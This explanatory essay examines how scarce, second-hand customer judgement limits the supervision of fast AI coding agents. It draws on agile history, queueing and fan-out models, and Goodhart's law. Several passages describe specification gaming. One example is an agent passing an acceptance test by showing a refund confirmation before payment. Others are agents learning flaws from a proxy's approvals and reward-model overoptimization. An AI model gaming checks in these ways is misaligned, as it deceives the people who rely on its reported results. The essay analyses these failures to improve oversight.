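# Customer availability and proxy product owners as limits on supervising fast AI agents

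## The customer's job in iterative development, and who ends up doing it

Iterative software development means building a program in short cycles, usually of days or weeks, and reviewing the result of each cycle before planning the next. The best-known iterative methods are the agile methods, which spread from the late 1990s as an alternative to projects that began with a complete written specification. An agile team starts with much less in writing, so it relies on someone from the customer's side to answer the programmers' questions and judge what they build. This person is called the on-site customer in Extreme Programming (XP) and the product owner in Scrum, another agile method.

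Iterative development works only if the customer has the time and authority to make decisions. Interview studies from the early 2000s onwards found many of these customers overloaded, and organisations often send someone else to answer on their behalf. AI agents, which write a growing share of software, again make development depend on the customer's availability, because they can finish a piece of work well before anyone is free to look at it.

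### A person in place of a document

Kent Beck, the programmer who created Extreme Programming (XP), described the older "waterfall" sequence in *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming* (1999). Programmers asked users for everything they wanted, designed it, coded it and then tested it. Beck wrote that users did not know what they wanted, contradicted themselves and changed their minds, and that programmers judged their own progress poorly. He proposed analysing, designing, coding and testing a little at a time throughout the project, so that nobody has to settle a detail long before the team needs it.

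An XP team starts by writing down a set of user stories. Wells (1999), in *User Stories*, described a story as about three sentences in the customer's vocabulary, with just enough detail for programmers to estimate the work at one to three weeks without distractions. When the programmers come to build the story, they get the full requirement from the customer face to face. Jeffries, in *Essential XP*, called the card a token for the requirement. The customer explains the requirement in conversation and then specifies it with an acceptance test, an example that shows whether the team has done what she asked. Alistair Cockburn, another early agile writer, described a story as a promise for conversation, the phrase behind the title of O'Reilly's *Stories Are Promises for Conversation*. Wells thought a release plan should have about 80 stories, give or take 20. A plan with 80 stories commits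 the customer to at least 80 conversations and 80 judgements of finished work, plus any questions that come up partway through a story.

Methods that rely on a document carry a different risk. *Get Ready for Agile Methods, with Care* (Boehm, 2002) compares agile methods with "plan-driven" ones, which invest in written requirements and designs. Agile teams keep much of what they know in their heads, and may make a serious mistake because nobody notices a gap in that knowledge. Plan-driven teams write it down, where outside experts can review it, but rapid change makes the documents obsolete or very expensive to maintain. Boehm wrote that plan-driven work can comfortably handle changes to around one percent of requirements a month. Documents are also more available than people, since any number of programmers can read one at once, at any hour, while a person answers one question at a time and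 for only part of the day.

Practitioners noticed early that slow answers from customers disrupt development. Wake, in *Extreme Programming for the Customer, Programmer, Manager*, recalled a marketing manager who moved into a large room with a project team and answered questions as they arose. The manager admitted that when he was in his own office, he would get a voicemail and put off replying for a day or two. Meanwhile, the developers guessed or worked on something less important. O'Reilly's *The Myth of the On-Site Customer* similarly reports that without timely answers, development stalls and developers have to make their best guess. Beck's rule was that XP programmers "simply don't go ahead based on their own guesses", but it seems that many did.

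### The on-site customer and the product owner

Beck's fuller definition comes from his book on XP, and early practitioners quoted it on a shared wiki page, *Onsite Customer*. He asked for a real customer who would sit with the programmers and be "available to answer questions, resolve disputes, and set small-scale priorities". Fowler (2004), in *Onsite Customer*, wrote that the customer comes from the business side of the organisation, stands to benefit from the system, decides what each feature is worth to the business and describes the requirements. The customer is often a small team.

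It was unclear from the start how much of a working week this takes. Beck wrote that the customer sits with the team full-time. Fowler thought customers could keep their regular jobs if they were physically present, and Wake told readers with other work that they would "probably be able to do a little". But his list of duties is long for a part-time post. During each cycle the customer answers questions, writes acceptance tests, runs them every day and adjusts the plan, and at the end accepts the release. Wake also pointed out that many of the programmers' questions require a decision because they have no factual answer to look up.

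Schwaber and Sutherland's *Scrum Guide* (2020) makes Scrum's product owner accountable for the value of what the team produces and for the product backlog, the ordered list of what the product needs. The product owner is one person, not a committee. During a sprint, a fixed-length cycle of a month or less, the developers can clarify and renegotiate the scope of the work with the product owner as they learn more. Only the product owner can cancel the sprint. The 2020 edition was still the official one in November 2026, according to Vizdos in *Scrum Guide*.

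The Scrum Guide doesn't require the product owner to sit with the team, or even to be a customer. Product owners may represent the needs of many stakeholders, and may delegate the work while staying accountable for it. Schwaber and Sutherland define the role by who is accountable for the outcome, rather than by where the person comes from and sits, as Beck and Fowler did for their customer. A Scrum product owner can therefore fully meet the definition while speaking for users whose job he or she has never done.

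### Good representatives and proxies

Richard Turner and Barry Boehm warned in CrossTalk (2003), a journal of defence software engineering, that a customer's organisation asked for a full-time representative may send whoever it can most easily spare. Wells had similarly warned in *The Customer is Always Available* (1997) that the customer's department may try to pass off a trainee as an expert. Turner and Boehm used their analysis of more than 100 electronic-services projects at the University of Southern California to draw up five criteria for a representative, who should be collaborative, representative, authorized, committed and knowledgeable (CRACK).

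Each criterion is meant to prevent a particular failure. People who are not collaborative sow discord and damage the team's morale. Those who are not representative of the users lead the developers to build something the users will not accept. Those without authority cause delays while they seek permission, or make promises they have no right to make. Those who are not committed skip the preparation and are missing when the developers need them most, and those who lack knowledge cause delays, bad products or both. Turner and Boehm give no success rates with the list, so it is better read as the judgement of people who had watched many projects than as a measurement.

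They illustrate it with the payroll project at Chrysler that is usually considered the first XP project. Its first on-site customer had a clear idea of the system she wanted, was with the team every day and supplied stories that were easy to estimate. Halfway through, a new customer replaced her. The new customer was also present most of the time and available for questions, but the stories were less clear, and the project was eventually cancelled. Other things changed at the same time, so the case doesn't show that the new customer caused the cancellation. It does show that a customer can be available without knowing as clearly what to ask for.

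Boehm's earlier article reports that when customer representatives fell short on these criteria, the products generally failed to go into successful use, even though they might satisfy the representatives.

A proxy is a person who answers questions or accepts work on behalf of the customer or product owner without being one or holding full authority. A proxy lacks at least one of the five criteria, most often authority or a real claim to represent the users. Someone who met all five would be a customer representative in everything but title. A consultant describes a typical case in InformIT's *Agile Product Management with Scrum*. A vice-president of product management was the product owner for an important product but didn't have enough time for the team, so the team's business analyst stood in. The analyst did most of the work, but the vice-president still set priorities and decided whether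 to accept results. Conflict then increased, decisions slowed and morale fell.

Opinion on proxies is divided. The post *What is a "Proxy" Product Owner?* (2017), on the site of the training organisation Scrum.org, presents the proxy as a middleman with no budget, no say over the product's vision and no final authority over the backlog. In the comments, one reader objected that a proxy keeps a team moving when the product owner is away, and another that the role makes sense when the team belongs to an outside supplier. The wiki page on the on-site customer gives an example that supports them. Mohammed Qattan, who could not have his customer in the room, used his quality-assurance staff as stand-ins. They met the customer daily and answered the developers only when they were completely sure. Otherwise they telephoned the customer or held the question for a day. Qattan was delighted with the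 result, though he was judging his own arrangement. Still, his stand-ins were sensible to accept some delay rather than pass off a guess as the customer's decision.

### Three tasks on one refund screen

The customer's job covers two kinds of judgement, clarification and acceptance, and the programmers have a third, technical review. Suppose a shop wants a screen on which its support staff can issue refunds. Clarifications are decisions about what the shop wants, which someone gives before or during the work, such as whether the money goes back to the buyer's card or becomes store credit, and whether a clerk can refund a large sum without asking a manager. Acceptance happens once the screen exists, when someone tries it and decides whether it is what the shop wanted. In technical review, someone reads and tests the code to check that it is correct, safe and maintainable, including whether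 a double click pays the buyer twice or a clerk can approve a refund to himself.

The screen can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, the code may have no bugs, but the screen is useless if it requires an order number that callers never have to hand. Staff may also love using a screen that sometimes pays out twice.

| Task | In XP | In Scrum | With one developer and an AI agent |
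|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | On-site customer | Product owner | Often the developer |
| Acceptance | On-site customer, with acceptance tests | Product owner and stakeholders, at the sprint review | Often the developer |
| Technical review | Programmers, working in pairs and with unit tests | Developers, against the Definition of Done | The developer, sometimes with a colleague |

Both agile methods leave technical review to the developers. Beck had customers write the functional tests for each story and programmers write the unit tests. He traced the strict split between business and technical decisions to the architect Christopher Alexander, who wanted a building's occupants to make the big decisions about it. In Scrum, the developers hold their work to a Definition of Done, a formal statement of the quality the product requires, and may not present an item at the sprint review until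 it complies. Scrum is less clear about acceptance. Schwaber and Sutherland ask the team and its stakeholders to inspect the results together but never explicitly give the product owner the power to accept or reject a finished item, although the InformIT consultant assumes the product owner has it.

AI safety researchers make a similar distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has one section on specification and validation, which concern a system's purpose, and another on verification, which concerns whether the system works as specified. The distinction is easy to overlook in practice, because most of the available data on how people check AI-written code cover only technical review.

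### The developer who directs an agent

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human input between them. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it has finished or needs a person. In its example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit that the agent does not know. With the user's permission, it can look up the policy and carry on. Other gaps are matters of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. On the refund screen, an agent could find out from the existing code which payment service the shop uses, but not whether the shop would rather give store credit.

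The supervisor, who directs an agent and judges its work, is now very often a software developer, who tends to do all three tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the common reasons why its coding agent stops and why users interrupt it. The same users choose between proposed approaches, clarify vague requests, supply technical corrections and approve actions before the agent takes them.

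A developer is usually well qualified for the technical part. For the rest, the developer at the shop is a proxy for the support staff, perhaps a committed and collaborative one, but with no experience of their calls and no authority over refund policy. The agile advice in O'Reilly's *An All-Too-Common Problem* is that customer proxies should meet all five criteria, be willing to stand up to the development team, and not belong to it, because of the conflict of interest. A developer who accepts the agent's work on the users' behalf breaks the last rule. Developers who build tools for themselves are an exception, because they are their own customers. Another is a support manager who directs an agent herself. She can speak for her staff with some confidence, though she may not be able to tell whether the code is safe.

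Weak acceptance leaves room for specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated or measured criterion while missing what the person wanted. People do this too. Gallup, the polling company, describes a call centre that defined good service as ending each call within 20 seconds, which encouraged staff to transfer callers or wrap up quickly whether or not they had helped them. Similarly, if the acceptance test for the refund screen checks only that a confirmation message appears, an agent could pass it with code that shows the message before the payment has gone through. Wake advised customers to record their decisions as acceptance tests, and such tests are an obvious target for an agent. But a test checks only what somebody thought to include, and a person who knows the clerks' work is more likely to notice what is missing.

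An agent that lacks an answer it needs is in the same position as Wake's developers waiting for the marketing manager. It can stop, and lose the speed that made it worth using, or it can guess. This raises the questions of how many decisions supervisors can make when work arrives faster than they can look at it, and how good those decisions are when one person makes them on another's behalf. Appointing more proxies allows more decisions but may make them worse, since each new proxy adds hours of attention without necessarily adding knowledge of what the users want.

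## A model of scarce and second-hand decisions

Simple models from queueing theory, robotics, economics and statistics give a rough idea of how far one person's judgement limits the work of fast agents. This section applies them to the shop from the refund example, assuming that its support manager answers the agents' questions on several projects and accepts their finished work. The figures about her are illustrative, not measured, but they show which changes in her workload matter a great deal and which hardly matter.

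### Decisions in a queue

Let *a* be the average number of questions and finished results that reach the manager each hour, and *m* the average number she can decide in an hour. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, assumes that items arrive at random and that she deals with them one at a time. It also assumes that the time per decision varies at random, with many short decisions and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). As long as *a* is smaller than *m*, the average decision delay in hours, from an item's arrival to her answer, is

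T = 1 / (m − a)

If a decision takes her 20 minutes on average, *m* is 3, and the delay depends on arrivals as follows.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time in use | Average decision delay | Average number of items with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 hour | 2 |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9 |
| 3.3 | 110% | Grows without end | Grows by 0.3 an hour |

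Going from 2 to 2.7 arrivals an hour gives her 35 percent more work but more than triples the delay. Random arrivals come in bunches, and she can clear a bunch only in time she would otherwise have free. She has 20 free minutes an hour at 2 arrivals but only six at 2.7. Above 3 she has none, so the backlog grows for as long as work arrives at that rate. A supervisor who must answer quickly therefore needs a lot of free time, though whoever plans her week may see it as waste.

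*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, expresses the same limit as a condition. The number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly must not exceed the time reviewers have. If it persistently does, the paper argues, oversight comes to exist in name only.

In practice few people let a backlog grow for ever, because they can decide faster. If the manager cuts her average decision from 20 minutes to 15, *m* rises to 4, and the delay at 3.3 arrivals an hour drops to under an hour and a half. However, her decisions may get worse, and the queueing formula has no term for their quality. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion leaves examiners fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This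 is only an analogy for her case, because patent examination is closer to technical review than to acceptance.

Delay also depends on how much decision times vary. Let *v* be the variance of the time per decision divided by the square of its average. It is 0 if every decision takes equally long, and 1 in the model above. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result of queueing theory to people who review AI output. In the manager's symbols, it is

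average wait before she starts = (a/m) / (1 − a/m) × (1 + v)/2 × 1/m

At 2 arrivals an hour, items wait an average of 40 minutes for a decision that takes 20 minutes on average. If every decision took exactly 20 minutes, the average wait would be 20 minutes.

AI assistance is likely to increase this variation, since most drafts need only a quick look but a few come back later for long repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example with made-up but plausible numbers. By hand, a task takes a team one hour of attention on average, with little variation. With AI, reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes well over two hours to repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while *v* rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If half a task arrives each hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though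 AI reduces the total attention needed. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, waits are shorter with AI because the lower average time outweighs the extra variation. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait falls from about five hours by hand to about three with AI.

AI drafts can stop an overloaded queue from growing, but only if reviewing them and repairing the errors takes less attention than doing the work by hand. With the same figures and 1.1 tasks arriving an hour, the team would have to give at least 61 percent of the tasks to AI. Even drafts written in seconds may not help if they take too long to check.

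Several of these assumptions are unrealistic for agents. Their results often arrive in batches rather than at random. If they finish twelve overnight, the manager needs four hours in the morning to clear them, even if nothing else comes in. A single rate *m* also lumps together different tasks. She may settle a question about store credit in a minute and need an hour to try out a whole screen, and she can't do the technical review at all. An agent that stops until she answers also sends her nothing more while it waits, so four such agents can never put more than four items in her queue. The backlog can grow without limit only if agents carry on without her or people keep starting new ones.

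### How many agents one person can supervise

For agents that do stop and wait, research on people who control several robots at once offers a more suitable formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots one person can operate effectively the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time *N*, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time *I*, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

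F = N/I + 1

For example, suppose each interaction takes the manager 15 minutes and an agent then runs for 45 minutes. While it runs, she can attend to three others, so she can supervise four in total, a fan-out of four. If a faster agent finishes in 10 minutes, she has time for only two thirds of another interaction, and the fan-out drops to about 1.7.

Faster agents therefore reduce the number she can supervise, but not the amount she gets done. At 15 minutes per interaction, she can complete four interactions an hour, whether with four slow agents or with two fast ones that each wait five minutes for her between jobs. The extra speed helps only if an agent does more work between interactions, and then she usually has more to judge each time. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down also raises its neglect time, which doesn't help with a task where speed matters. Fan-out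 is therefore a poor target, and the work an agent completes per minute of attention is a better one.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested how robot speed affects fan-out, measured as the average number of robots in motion. Groups of eight people competed for prizes by guiding simulated robots through mazes to find targets. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle. Doubling their speed cut fan-out from 2.54 to 1.21, and tripling it cut fan-out to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. For robots that could bounce off obstacles, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62.

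Multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed gives a rough measure of the ground they covered. This measure hardly changed as the simplest robots got faster, and it rose by about 80 percent when the bouncing robots went five times as fast. Speed seems to have helped only where the robots could solve small problems without help. Robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.11 in the first competition, compared with 1.46 for the simplest kind. Their fan-out was 9.09 when the mazes had fewer obstacles.

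Both *N* and *I* depend on the supervisor as well as the machine. When Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a user, their figures were much too high. Real users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, or gave them shorter goals because they didn't trust them. An agent's longest unaided run may similarly overstate how long a supervisor will leave it alone. Interaction time includes working out which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, and both take longer with more robots. If keeping track of four agents lengthens the manager's interactions from 15 minutes to 20, she can supervise only 3.25 agents.

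Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time *W* that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

F = N/(I + W) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the manager's agents wait 15 minutes on average, she can supervise 2.5 slow ones instead of 4, and 1.3 fast ones instead of 1.7.

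Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Waits that nobody noticed averaged 264 seconds, against 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the computer helped. The drop was smallest in the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are unreliable, but an overstretched supervisor plausibly loses more time to unnoticed problems than to the visible queue. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did markedly worse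 once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The manager is busy 70 percent of the time at 2.1 arrivals an hour.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) extends this work to AI agents. It describes oversight as the allocation of scarce attention and treats escalation, in which an agent refers a decision upwards, as a basic mechanism. Agents that ask reliably would remove many of the unnoticed waits. But an agent that has misunderstood what the shop wants without detecting the mistake has no reason to ask. Waiting is also less serious for a coding agent, which sits idle, than for a drone that may fly into enemy fire. The formula with *W* is therefore probably too pessimistic for agents, except where the supervisor is idle too because she doesn't know that anyone needs her.

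### Waiting or guessing

An agent with a question can wait for the manager or guess her answer. Let *D* be the cost of waiting, *q* the chance that the guess is wrong, and *K* the cost of the rework if it is. Guessing is cheaper on average when

q × K < D

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether refunds should go back to the buyer's card or become store credit. It is 90 percent likely to guess right, and changing the screen after a wrong guess would take five hours, so guessing adds half an hour of rework on average. If the manager is busy 90 percent of the time, an answer takes 3 hours 20 minutes, so the agent should guess. But if nobody notices a wrong guess until hundreds of buyers have received the wrong kind of refund, fixing it might take 50 hours. Guessing then adds five hours of rework on average, so the agent should wait for an answer.

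The break-even chance of error is *D* divided by *K*. If a mistake costs five hours and the supervisor answers in one hour, the agent should guess only if it is at least 80 percent sure. If the answer takes 3 hours 20 minutes, the agent should guess even if it is twice as likely to be wrong as right. An agent that follows this sensible rule can therefore guess wrong most of the time when its supervisor is slow to answer.

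Reviewers face a similar choice about which results to check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer should examine an AI draft only if the chance of an error is above

cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

A minute spent on one draft delays every item behind it, so each review causes more total delay when the queue is long. The reviewer then lets more drafts through unread and looks less closely at the rest. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the threshold for reading a draft rises from an 11 percent chance of error to 33 percent when risky drafts become more common. A careful reviewer would therefore check less when more drafts deserve checking. The same could happen to acceptance if the manager tries out only the screens that look doubtful, though some of the worst misunderstandings will look normal.

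Wrong guesses also add to the manager's queue, so guessing reduces her workload only if the questions it saves outnumber the problems it sends back. Suppose 2.7 new items reach her each hour, and one item in ten later comes back for another decision. Counting the repeats, she gets 3 an hour, which is all she can handle, so the queue grows without end.

Judging each guess separately can mislead too. Suppose the refund screen raises ten questions, and the agent is 90 percent likely to guess each one right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Each guess adds half an hour of expected rework, which is less than a wait of 3 hours 20 minutes, but ten guesses add five hours. The agent would do better to ask all ten questions at once, as long as the manager can answer them in a single conversation that isn't much longer than usual.

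But guesses are rarely independent. If the agent wrongly assumes that buyers, rather than support staff, will use the screen, it will get many of the ten questions wrong together. In the extreme case, all ten guesses are right 90 percent of the time and all ten are wrong the rest of the time. The average number of wrong guesses is still one, but a single question about who will use the screen would remove the whole risk. The agent's ability to identify the question on which the others depend therefore matters a great deal.

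The rule also adds up hours that aren't equally valuable. An agent's waiting time matters little if it can do something else, and its rework matters little if it can rewrite the screen in ten minutes. *K* is then mostly the harm done before anyone notices the mistake, plus the time the manager needs to find it and look again. For choices that are easy to reverse, an agent can guess and carry on without waiting for her, though she still has to read a list of its guesses and correct the wrong ones.

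### Machine output and human judgement as complements

So far the manager's time has limited the number of decisions. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe more generally how one scarce input limits the value of another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by one percent. It is high for inputs that easily replace each other, and zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

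Let *M* be the amount of machine output, *H* the amount of human effort, *w* the weight of machine output in production and *s* the elasticity of substitution. Economists often assume that total output *Y* is

Y = [w × M^k + (1 − w) × H^k]^(1/k), where k = (s − 1)/s

With one unit of each input and equal weights, *Y* is 1. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which makes *k* equal to −3. Doubling machine output while human effort stays fixed then raises the total by 21 percent. As *M* grows further, M^−3 shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Even unlimited machine output therefore raises the total by only 26 percent. Doubling human effort would double the ceiling.

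The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. Demirer and colleagues give its general form as (1 − w)^(s/(s − 1)), where w is the weight on machine output and s is the elasticity, for elasticities below 1. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited machine output would double the total, and at 1 or above there would be no ceiling. With the elasticity at 0.25 and nine tenths of the weight on machine output, the total could rise by 115 percent. The 26 percent figure therefore illustrates how strong complements behave and is not a forecast.

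Demirer and colleagues' model has several stages, from lines of code to finished releases, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. If every stage had equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 and fixed human effort, unlimited output at the start would raise output by 26 percent at the next stage, 10 percent at the one after and about 5 percent at the third. So a modest improvement late in the process can raise final output more than a huge one early on. The shop might gain more from a tool that helps the manager try out a screen in five minutes than from an agent that writes it ten times faster.

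The least realistic assumption is that human effort stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues assume this to keep the model simple, and say that developers would in practice shift their effort between stages. A developer who no longer writes code by hand can spend the time on clarification and acceptance. But this does not give the support manager any more time, so the extra hours of judgement come from a proxy.

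### What a proxy gains and loses

Suppose a developer acts as the manager's proxy for half of her decisions and is as quick as she is. At 2.7 arrivals an hour, each of them gets 1.35, and the average delay falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to 36 minutes. At 2 arrivals an hour, it falls from an hour to 30 minutes. Suppose also that the developer is wrong 20 percentage points more often than the manager, and that each mistake wastes five hours. The extra mistakes then waste an average of half an hour per decision, counting the manager's decisions as well. The proxy saves much more time than the mistakes waste if the manager would otherwise be 90 percent busy, but only as much if she would be 67 percent busy. This leaves out the extra decisions that mistakes cause, but it suggests why organisations appoint proxies for overloaded customers even when they know the proxies are worse.

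The loss is different when the proxy chooses among many results. Agents can quickly produce ten versions of the refund screen and let someone pick the best. Suppose the versions differ in their true value, which is how good the manager would find each one if she tried it properly. The developer gives each version a score. Assume that the true values and the scores are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line. Their correlation *r* measures fidelity. It is 1 if the developer ranks the versions exactly as the manager would, and 0 if the scores are unrelated to her view.

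The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the manager picks from ten versions, the shop gains 1.54 standard deviations of true value over taking one at random. If the developer picks, the winner is 1.54 above average on the developer's scale, but the expected gain in true value is only *r* times that, or 0.92 at a correlation of 0.6. With 100 versions, the gain would be 2.51 if the manager picks and 1.50 if the developer does.

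A version's high score reflects both merit and error in its favour, and choosing the highest score selects for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for separating them when a score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of an unusually high score that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the noise.

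Extra attempts can make up for poor fidelity, but it takes many of them. The developer needs 100 versions to do about as well as the manager does with ten. Agents may easily produce the other 90, but a human proxy has to look at them all, so the queue that the proxy was meant to shorten grows again. A model stand-in can score 100 versions in minutes, so its fidelity matters even more. Several recent experiments have studied that fidelity.

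### Errors that selection makes worse

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, more attempts never hurt on average, because large errors are rare and the highest scores still partly reflect true value. More attempts can hurt if some bad results look excellent to the proxy. Suppose one version in 50 shows the refund confirmation before the payment has gone through. The developer always prefers this version because it feels fast, but its true value is two standard deviations below average. The table gives the average gain in true value from picking the version the developer likes best.

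| Versions | Manager picks | Proxy with correlation 0.6 picks | Same proxy, with one version in 50 flawed in this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | −1.54 |

Ten versions include at least one such flaw 18 percent of the time, and 100 versions do 87 percent of the time. The proxy does best with about six versions, and each additional version makes the expected result worse. The flaw is equally common however many versions the agent produces, but the proxy seldom sees it when there are only a few. An agent that learns from the proxy's approvals is more dangerous than one that produces versions at random, because it may learn to produce the flaw.

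This is a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The call centre's 20-second target is an everyday example.

The harm depends on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a proxy's score as the true goal plus an independent error, and study what happens to the goal under selection for ever higher scores. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal reaches a plateau,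 and further selection neither helps nor harms. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further selection does harm. This happens when the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous values far more common than a normal distribution does, and their tail is thicker than the goal's.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for errors with thick tails: selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation, can be counterproductive. The limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. At the developer's 0.6 the formula gives 133 percent, so on this rule any selection might do harm. That is a worst case for a person judging refund screens, whose errors are probably not so extreme. Still, a respectable correlation is little evidence that the very highest scores are accurate, and those are the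 scores that matter when an agent makes many attempts.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a proxy may make larger mistakes about some kinds of result than about others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, raising the score still raises the goal, even when the goal and the error are related. The paper calls this case benign, although the correlation between score and goal falls to zero in the limit. The result is reassuring about ordinary errors of judgement, but it doesn't cover the false confirmation message, because that error is not normally distributed.

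In an experiment with language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as a proxy's score went up, true value first rose and then fell. A large reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, acted as the customer, and its scores stood for true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these labels were used to train smaller reward models as proxies. Each proxy then either chose the best of up to 60,000 answers from a language model or served as the target for further training. Normal noise alone can't produce a decline, so the proxies must have made some more harmful kind of error. The models were from the GPT-3 generation and the customer was a model, so the experiment shows how the effect works but not how large it is with people and current agents.

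AI developers often try to limit such failures in training by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the penalty did not measurably improve the true score for a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why the penalty may fail. When errors have heavy tails, a very high score is most likely due to one extreme error rather than real merit, and the penalty cannot rule out a model that earns such scores without being any more useful. When errors are milder, the paper finds that good outcomes remain possible.

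In Gao and colleagues' experiment, better proxies delayed the decline, and larger reward models and more labels both led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the proxies predicted the customer's preferences barely better than chance. Current models start with far more information and probably need fewer examples, and a developer who has spent a week on the support desk may need fewer still. But someone who knows what the clerks want has to supply those examples, or at least correct the proxy's mistakes, and at the shop that person is the manager, who already had too little time.

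## Interview studies of overloaded and absent customers

### The first Extreme Programming customer

The programmers on C3, Chrysler's payroll project, had about as much access to their customers as a team can have. In *Chrysler Goes to "Extremes"* (Distributed Computing, 1998), the team described one large room with the customers' space right next to the programmers. A programmer with a question walked over and got an immediate answer.

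The customers had a lot to do under this arrangement. They wrote the stories, chose which ones went into each three-week cycle, joined a daily meeting and sat in on the more interesting design sessions. They also owned more than 600 acceptance tests. Each test described an employee, calculated that employee's pay and checked tens or hundreds of results. The customers used the outcomes to decide whether the system was ready for release.

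According to a common account, the first customer representative resigned because of burnout and stress a few months after the system went live in May 1997, and Chrysler could not replace her. The usual source is *Will Extreme Programming Kill Your Customer?*, a position paper that team member Chet Hendrickson wrote for a workshop on the human issues in agile development at OOPSLA 2001, a programming conference. Hendrickson also co-wrote the 1998 article, which praises the arrangement and doesn't mention that anyone had left.

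The claim that she was not replaced seems to be wrong. Turner and Boehm described a successor who was less clear about what he wanted, and an anonymous contributor to the C2 wiki's *Was Chrysler Comprehensive Compensation Success* also mentions a second customer. The contributor reports that after the cancellation, this customer said he had never thought the idea was really to extend the system to more groups of employees. Yet the team wrote in 1998 that it expected to add 60,000 employees in mid-1999. If the quotation is accurate, the programmers and their customer disagreed about the purpose of the project, even though he was there most of the time to answer questions.

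That condition is quite uncertain, since the remark is second-hand. Fowler (2004) wrote in *C3* that he had seen no analysis of the project based on much knowledge of the facts. He had been a part-time consultant there until late 1996, and thought that a full account should come from people who were on the team full-time. New development stopped in 1999, and nobody has shown that the first customer's exhaustion was the reason. The case still suggests that the job can wear out a capable person even when the rest of the team thinks everything is going well.

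### Long hours on eleven projects

Angela Martin, Robert Biddle and James Noble, researchers in New Zealand and Canada, investigated how common this experience was among XP customers. *The XP Customer Role in Practice* (2004) reported three case studies in which the customer's role was pressured, stressful and possibly unsustainable. By the time they published *The XP Customer Team* (2009), the researchers had interviewed 66 people on eleven projects in different countries.

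The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built an explanation from what they heard and saw instead of testing an initial hypothesis. They interviewed customers, programmers, coaches, testers and senior managers individually, and transcribed the recordings. Interviewees checked the transcripts and the researchers' interpretations of them. The researchers also observed the projects, and gave the organisations pseudonyms such as KiwiCorp and OwlCorp.

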